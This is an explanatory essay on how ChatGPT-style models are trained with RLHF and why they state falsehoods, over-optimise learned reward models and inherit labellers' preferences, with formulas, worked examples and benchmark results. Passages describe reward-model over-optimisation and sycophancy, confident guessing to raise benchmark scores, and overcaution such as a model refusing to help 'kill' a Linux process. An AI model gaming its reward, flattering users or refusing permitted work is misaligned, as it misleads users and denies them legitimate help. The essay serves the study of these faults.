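# Limitations of ChatGPT-style models: factual error, reward-model over-optimisation and dependence on labeller judgement

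## How ChatGPT was trained, and the faults OpenAI listed at its release

ChatGPT is a conversational program that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a language model, a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

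OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn such a network into an assistant. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI (2022) briefly described this method in the post that announced ChatGPT, then listed five limitations of the product. The list raises three concerns that have outlasted the original model. Such models state falsehoods confidently, pick up unwanted habits when they are trained too hard to raise a learned score, and learn the preferences of a fairly small group of paid people.

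### Three stages and two formulas

OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, its earlier instruction-following model, apart from slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those methods in full. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already applied the core methods to summaries of Reddit posts.

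OpenAI first had people write whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them. OpenAI calls these people "AI trainers", while most papers call them labellers or annotators. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it converted to dialogue, and trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series to imitate both. Its release post gives no dataset sizes, but the InstructGPT examples covered about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits).

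Next came the rankings. OpenAI took conversations between labellers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it, and had labellers put them in order of quality. Records of this kind are preference data. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs for each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to the data, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Fitting means adjusting the network to make this quantity, the pairwise loss, as small as possible on average:

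loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the gap between the two scores, σ gives the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the answer the labeller did in fact prefer, and the loss is larger when that probability is lower. If a long answer scores 2 and a short one scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labellers will choose the long answer 73 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the long answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the short one, in which case training moves the two scores towards each other.

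Only the difference between the rewards for two answers matters. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a reward of 2 has meaning only in comparison with the rewards for other answers. Reward models also don't predict preferences very accurately. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some of their labellers and tested them on those of others. The models picked the preferred answer 72.4 per cent of the time for labellers in the training group and 69.6 per cent for those outside it. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, which left little room for a much higher score.

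In the last stage the language model itself changes. Researchers now call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions; here the action is a whole answer. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small, limited steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT this stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The quantity to maximise is:

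reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and is zero if they haven't moved. β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. If the starting model gives each of the two answers above half the time, its average reward is 1.5. A policy that always gave the long answer would get a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be 0.69, so with β at 1 its score after the penalty would be only 1.31, worse than with no training. The best policy at that β gives the long answer 73 per cent of the time and scores 1.62. If β is cut to 0.2, the best policy gives the long answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the labellers' predicted preference for it is the same as before.

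Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. They also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI ran several rounds of ranking and PPO. Both formulas are still in use, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) gives them in nearly the same form.

### Wrong answers

Neither formula contains a term for whether an answer is true, and the first item on OpenAI's list is that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". This is commonly called hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Ouyang and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for invented material in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the input. By that measure, the training method reduced hallucination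 from 41 per cent of cases in GPT-3, the starting model, to 21 per cent in InstructGPT.

OpenAI gave three reasons why factual errors are hard to fix completely. One is that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" at the time. The reward model was trained only on labellers' rankings, so it can score a false answer that a labeller would have believed as highly as a correct one.

Another difficulty is that training a model to be cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", is called abstention. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on questions that invite common misconceptions, instructing the models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain. The InstructGPT models tended to give true but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 did so less. Abstention is only useful when the model would probably have answered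 wrongly, and recognising those cases depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80 per cent confidence, about eighty are correct.

The remaining reason concerns the written examples. OpenAI said the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the labeller writing the example can only go by what she knows. For example, a labeller asked who was mayor of a small town in 1931 might look up the name and write a good answer. But if the network didn't store that name during pretraining, training it to imitate her answer teaches it to give *some* name confidently whenever this type of question comes up. If the labeller doesn't know the name and writes "I don't know", she trains the model to answer the same way, even though it may have stored the name.

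The second limitation OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer it correctly after a slight rewording. OpenAI did not explain why. This sensitivity to wording makes it harder to train a model to abstain, because developers need evidence of which questions it can answer, and an "I don't know" that depends on the wording is poor evidence.

### Long answers and Goodhart's law

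ChatGPT was also "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed these faults to labellers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to "well-known over-optimization issues" in training.

These are different faults. If labellers really do like long answers, a reward model that favours length is predicting their preferences correctly, and the fault is in the data. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward, the score used in training, so far that the gold reward, the quality that score stands for, stops rising or starts to fall. A score that is a decent guide to ordinary answers can be a bad guide to the strange ones that hard optimisation produces. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives those words high scores. A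 long-winded answer is not enough on its own to show which fault produced it, and OpenAI does not say in its post how much each contributed.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what users want.

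Reward-model over-optimisation can also occur without PPO. In best-of-n sampling, a developer leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n optimises more strongly for that score. According to Lambert, PPO typically moves the policy much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does, so the two methods can reach the same nominal reward at quite different distances from that model.

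The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once a central bank tries to use them to guide policy. The law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is little more than a warning, since it doesn't specify when a measure fails or how quickly. Lambert makes a stronger claim about RLHF, calling over-optimisation unavoidable because the reward is only a learned approximation of what it is meant to measure.

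### The labellers' judgement

The preference for long answers is one example of how these models depend on the people who supply the data and on the instructions those people receive. Ouyang and colleagues describe another. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Labellers may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned the same preference.

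OpenAI's fourth limitation, that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked, may have a similar origin. OpenAI did not explain the limitation in its post, but Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. OpenAI reused the InstructGPT examples for ChatGPT, and labellers following those instructions will produce few examples of an assistant asking for clarification. Testing this conjecture would take an experiment with different instructions.

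The last fault OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes showed bias or complied with harmful requests, despite efforts to make it refuse them. OpenAI added a separate automatic filter, which it expected to miss some harmful content and block some harmless content. People have to decide what counts as harmful, and in the InstructGPT work their priorities changed between stages. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers used to judge the result. Models can also refuse too much. Lambert reproduces an early chat model's reply to a user who wanted to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, in which the model declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such replies more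 to the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings than to RLHF as a method.

Labellers can also reward sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. OpenAI's list does not include it, but Lambert counts it among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. He adds that preference data can reinforce it by giving too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy. Sycophancy therefore involves factual error, over-optimisation and dependence on labellers' judgement.

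### What developers have added since 2022

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training. Four additions to the process directly concern the faults OpenAI listed.

The largest is the verifiable reward, a training score that comes from an automatic check instead of human judgement. The check might be a unit test for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used such rewards in 2024 on only about 10,000 prompts, after a stage with about a million preference pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used them on a large scale to train its reasoning model R1, released in 2025. Verifiable rewards supply a source of truth, but only where a checker exists. Advice, essays and most open questions have none, so R1's final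 stage combined verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models.

Developers also train models to use tools, including web search. The model writes a request, a separate system runs it and returns the results, and the model continues its answer with those results in its context. The answer then depends less on what the model stored during pretraining. OpenAI published an earlier example in 2021, before ChatGPT, called WebGPT, which answered questions using a browser.

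A third change is the shift from human to synthetic data that Lambert describes. A language model does some of the grading that labellers used to do, sometimes using a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. These graders are cheaper than people, but they are still trained models, so Goodhart's law applies to them too.

Companies now publish documents that state how their models should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, which it updated alongside Claude Opus 4.5. Lambert values such documents because they let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its makers intended. Without one, a user cannot tell whether a refusal was deliberate or an accident of training. Lambert says it is a major unknown how much effort each company puts into making its models comply. A written specification also moves some of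 the judgement from labellers to the people who write it, although researchers had always exercised some of that judgement by writing the labelling instructions.

Different kinds of evidence on how far these additions have dealt with the faults of 2022 support different conclusions. Mathematical arguments establish what follows from assumptions about guessing, optimisation or disagreement, but not whether real systems meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though often in models much smaller than the ones people use. Error rates on current models measure how common a fault is on a particular set of questions, but rarely reveal why it occurs. A case from a deployed system proves that a fault reached real users, but not how often this happens. Studies of labellers, and of the opinions models express, help show whose preferences the training data record.

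## Mathematical arguments for why language models guess

In 2022 OpenAI explained ChatGPT's factual errors in a few informal sentences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a mathematical explanation. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds an experiment. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

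They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses at facts it has no way of knowing, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. The claim about pretraining is a theorem, but the claim about later training combines simple arithmetic with a view of how developers behave, which mathematics can't establish.

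Kalai and his co-authors use his birthday as a running example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the date three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, because he was born in the autumn.

### Writing answers and checking them

Kalai and colleagues proved that a language model makes errors if it matches its training text in one particular respect and can't tell valid statements from invalid ones. They could not prove this for every language model, because one that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free training set.

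Each text in a finite set of plausible texts belongs either to V, the valid texts, or to E, the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. All the training text comes from V, and err is the probability that the model generates a text in E.

Now use the same model as a checker. Half the texts it has to check come from the source of the training data, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random from E. The checker labels a text valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and labels it an error otherwise. The share of texts it labels wrongly is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

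err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the probability that a text generated by the model lies above the cut-off and the probability that a text from the training source does.

The proof deals separately with the checker's two kinds of mistake. If the checker labels an error as valid, the model must generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half the checking test, so the text's share of the test is 1/(2|E|). The model therefore generates the text more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

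Suppose instead that the checker labels valid texts as errors because the model gives each of them a probability below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model must still generate texts from below the cut-off about as often as the training source does. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for only a little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|. The rest must come from errors. The factor of 2 appears again because valid texts also make up half the test.

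The factor of 2 therefore comes from how the test is put together. The proof does not use word-by-word generation, so Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an opinion article critical of the preprint, is wrong to attribute the factor to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another.

To illustrate the bound, suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training data and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the checker labels all of them errors. These labels are correct except for the true date, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No answer has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, and the model's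 actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. The checker still rejects the correct date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. But all of the model's output now lies above the cut-off, and none of the training source's does, because the source would have given the date. δ is therefore 1, the bound falls below zero, and the theorem allows any error rate.

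The argument depends on pretraining keeping δ small. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose the model puts 70 per cent of its probability above the cut-off, but only 60 per cent of training text lies there. Multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by about 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would correct the mismatch and lower the average. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of this average's slope with respect to the multiplier, measured where the multiplier is 1. If δ isn't zero, the model has not reached a minimum, and further training should reduce δ, provided the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

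A small δ is a weak form of calibration and doesn't require a good model. A model that gave every text in the set the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. Training after pretraining optimizes for other objectives, so the argument no longer applies. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

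### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays, err_iiv has to be high because nothing else about a person predicts the date. Kalai and colleagues quantify this using an estimator that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Turing's method then estimates a one-in-five probability that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern someone whose birthday isn't in the training set.

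The model has no evidence about people whose birthdays are missing from its training data, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats those dates as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever rule the checker learned, it is then wrong about these people half the time on average. The model's error rate is at least about twice the checker's, so the model should get nearly all of these birthdays wrong. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

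The number of people who appear once in the training data matters only as an estimate of how many people are missing from it. The errors need not concern the people who appear once, since a model with a perfect memory would get all of them right.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. The term containing N is large for small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent for a million examples and about 18 per cent for 100 million. Summarising the bound as "at least about 20 per cent" is fair only for very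 large training sets.

The supplement also contains a nearly matching result in the other direction. An algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest, is calibrated and has an error rate close to the singleton rate. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the algorithm abstains only as often as that text does and otherwise still guesses on questions it has not seen.

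These results assume that the answers are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the last two assumptions fail. The theory fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is near zero and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

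Invented books and articles fit this explanation much less well. Authors and publishers publicise their work, so a real title usually appears on web pages and CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should be low, yet made-up references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note this mismatch. It doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but it means missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

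They suggest that the model itself may be a poor fit for the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The general theorem allows for this, because err_iiv can be high for any reason. They give two clearer cases of a poor fit:

- DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. Models receive text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.
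- An old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. After "completely out of" it can't tell whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so if both are equally common it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

In both cases we can say in advance what the model can't represent. Nobody has yet done this for references, so the suggestion remains a conjecture. There is some evidence that the subject affects how often models invent references. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in a Harvard journal on misinformation, cites a rate of only 0.6 per cent when researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad consensus. Repetition in the training data could explain that figure, but not why models get well-publicised titles wrong elsewhere.

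### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

These theorems don't rule out teaching a pretrained model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues explain why models still guess by looking at how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average, which is never less than the 0 it would get for abstaining. For example, a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

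"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, has language models rate answers to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer.

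Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2 per cent. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got slightly more questions right than o4-mini, 21.8 per cent against 20.2 per cent.

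This arithmetic identifies the best strategy for a model judged only by its score, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that scores influence which data, architectures and algorithms developers choose, but they did not measure how strong the influence is. OpenAI wrote in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Scoring affects a model more directly when the score is also the training signal. A verifiable reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else favours guessing in the same way.

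The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If guessing should pay only above some confidence threshold t, set t equal to L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

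| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Several American and Indian exams have already used negative marking, as have specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want developers to build it into the mainstream benchmarks, because rewarding a model on a hallucination test for declining to answer when unsure has little effect if other benchmarks penalise it for doing so. They also want the penalty stated in the question itself, an approach they later called an open rubric.

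They want each question to state the penalty for wrong answers because the right penalty depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, and companies will argue about which size is fair. If the question states the penalty, a single model could do best at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains.

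### A test on four models

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a consistency check, a simple method of reducing hallucination. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

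Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Marking unstated, no penalty | Marking unstated, penalty 1 | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
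| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty and no instructions, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raises every score. The check lowers GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 in the first column and raises it from 0.18 to 0.30 in the last.

The first two columns also show how the check changed GPT-5's answers. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Without the check, GPT-5 must have got about 49 per cent right and 44 per cent wrong. With it, those figures were 42 and 14 per cent, and the model abstained on the other 44 per cent. The check removed 30 percentage points of errors but also 7 points of correct answers, so the model would score lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

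The experiment is stronger evidence for using penalties than for stating them. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly raised the scores of models run without the check. With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore come from a second attempt, not from abstention.

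The models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with instructions but without the check, all four still scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. They were too confident, or did not adjust enough to the instructions.

The researchers also did not train any models. Their experiment shows which marking schemes would make this method look good to a developer, but not what would happen if companies adopted those schemes. Detectors of this sort find inconsistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*.

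### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning pretrained models with no further training. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or compute and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI makes the point more simply, saying that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Live Science nevertheless presented the preprint as a demonstration that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable.

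Other researchers have published proofs that hallucination is inevitable, and these proofs don't depend on pretraining. The best known, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

All current language models finish their computations within a certain kind of time limit, and a computer can make a numbered list of every program that does so. All possible inputs can be numbered too. We can then define the correct output for input 1 as something different from what program 1 gives, the correct output for input 2 as something different from what program 2 gives, and so on. Every program on the list, including every current language model, is then wrong at least once. The correct outputs are computable, since a computer can run program 1 on input 1 and change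 the result, and do the same for each later pair.

One mistake per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues extend the construction to give each model infinitely many. They define the correct output for each input n as something that none of models 1 to n gives. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on input 5 and every later one. They also apply the argument to a list containing only one model, and conclude that for any computable model there is some set of correct answers it fails to reproduce, however much it trains.

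The mathematics is sound, but the construction sets the correct answers so that the models on the list fail. It doesn't identify any question about birthdays or medicine that a model must get wrong, or show how often users would meet the failures. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the inevitability result but argues that the failures can be made rare enough to ignore. The paper compares them to non-computable functions, which are infinite in number but haven't stopped computers from being useful.

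The bigger problem is that these proofs can count abstention as an error. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. Later papers defend this choice. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces contradicts the request, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task.

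*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues infer that any model will give infinitely many wrong answers to such questions, and add that a model which declines to answer "reveals incompleteness". But their theorem covers only models whose output is 0 or 1, for "runs forever" or "halts", so it does not apply to a model that can also output "I don't know".

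Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "hallucination" means. No computable model can avoid hallucinating if the word covers every failure to give the right answer. But OpenAI and most users take it to mean a falsehood that the model states as fact, which a model can avoid by abstaining. Neither side believes that a model could answer every question correctly.

The counterexample of the database and calculator is not very reassuring, though, because such a program would be useless for most of what people ask ChatGPT to do. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The practical problem is how many useful answers a model has to withhold to avoid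 most of the false ones.

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but how well this works depends on how well it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing the answers, and easier for a small model than for a large one. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must judge how likely each of its answers is to be right.

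### Whether users would accept abstention

Open rubrics are an imperfect guide to everyday behaviour. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so tests that don't state their marking rules are closer to real use. A model could become very good at obeying stated penalties and still guess when none is stated. GPT-5 abstained on only about 7 per cent of SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained nothing about marking.

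A developer could state the threshold on the user's behalf. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues mention that it could go in the system message, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Someone would still have to choose the number. OpenAI's Model Spec only ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a correct answer, no answer and a wrong answer. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking, including one that makes the model answer when it is 5 per cent confident and one that makes it abstain when it is 95 per cent confident.

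The critic in Live Science expects that users would quickly leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30 per cent of queries. He calls 30 per cent a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis, but the preprint contains no estimate of how often a model would have to abstain in ordinary use. The 20 per cent in its birthday example is hypothetical and concerns only birthdays. His evidence about users comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements. This makes his worry reasonable but does not show how chatbot users would react.

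Research on chatbots supports part of this claim. Müller and colleagues review studies which found that people rely too much on confident wrong answers, and that they adjust their reliance and trust when a model expresses uncertainty. Users should rely less on doubtful answers, but a company selling subscriptions may fear that they will. These findings do not show whether people would stop using a product that abstained more often.

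A model can also express doubt in less blunt ways than saying "I don't know", such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues ignore these options for simplicity, and count a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. A model that left out only the date would give up much less than the 30 per cent figure suggests.

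The critic also objects to the expense of computation. A model that generates several answers and compares them uses more computing power than one that answers once, and the consistency check in the *Nature* experiment needs two answers and a judgement for every question. OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. This would help most if developers could train the model to recognise its own uncertainty instead of checking each answer while users wait. The critic accepts that the extra expense makes sense in medicine, finance and logistics, where a wrong answer can cost far more than the computation needed to prevent it.

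## Mathematical arguments for why optimising a learned score goes wrong

A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others. When a developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers, some are kept because they are good and others because the reward model overrated them. Keeping a smaller share of answers usually increases the average overrating among them, even if the errors average zero before selection.

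### Selecting on noise

In the simplest case, score = quality + noise, where quality and noise are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Since the two have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of the score. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2 and an expected noise of 2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for any two normal variances:

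expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of quality, expected quality is 0.8 times the score, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 3.2.

With equal variances, the answer selected by best-of-100 sampling has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8. With 10,000 draws, those figures rise to 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between score and quality widens from 1.8 to 2.7, but quality still improves. A developer who took the scores at face value would overestimate quality, but would still be right to choose the higher-scoring answer.

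Noise of this kind therefore makes quality rise by less than the score suggests, but it doesn't cause further optimisation to make answers worse. Gao and colleagues saw quality eventually fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise was involved.

### What turns a shortfall into a decline

Optimising a learned score lowers answer quality only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than answers that score slightly lower. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the score is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × an irrelevant feature, which could be length.

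| Answer | How often the model gives it | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst but has the highest score. With one draw, average quality is 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84, mostly by choosing A over B. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because C appears in 87 per cent of sets of 100 draws and is always chosen when it does. This problem is hard to detect from ordinary samples, because the correlation between score and quality across the model's normal output is 0.88.

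Gao and colleagues think that errors far from the training data caused most of the decline they saw. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons labellers made, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the labellers ranked, where the extra text may add nothing or do harm. The researchers had seen trained models give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

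Length can also distort a reward model's scores within the range of its training data. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to reward length itself, in which case padding raises the score without adding information. Padding alone only makes quality lag behind the score, but quality declines if the padding crowds out useful material or makes the answer harder to read.

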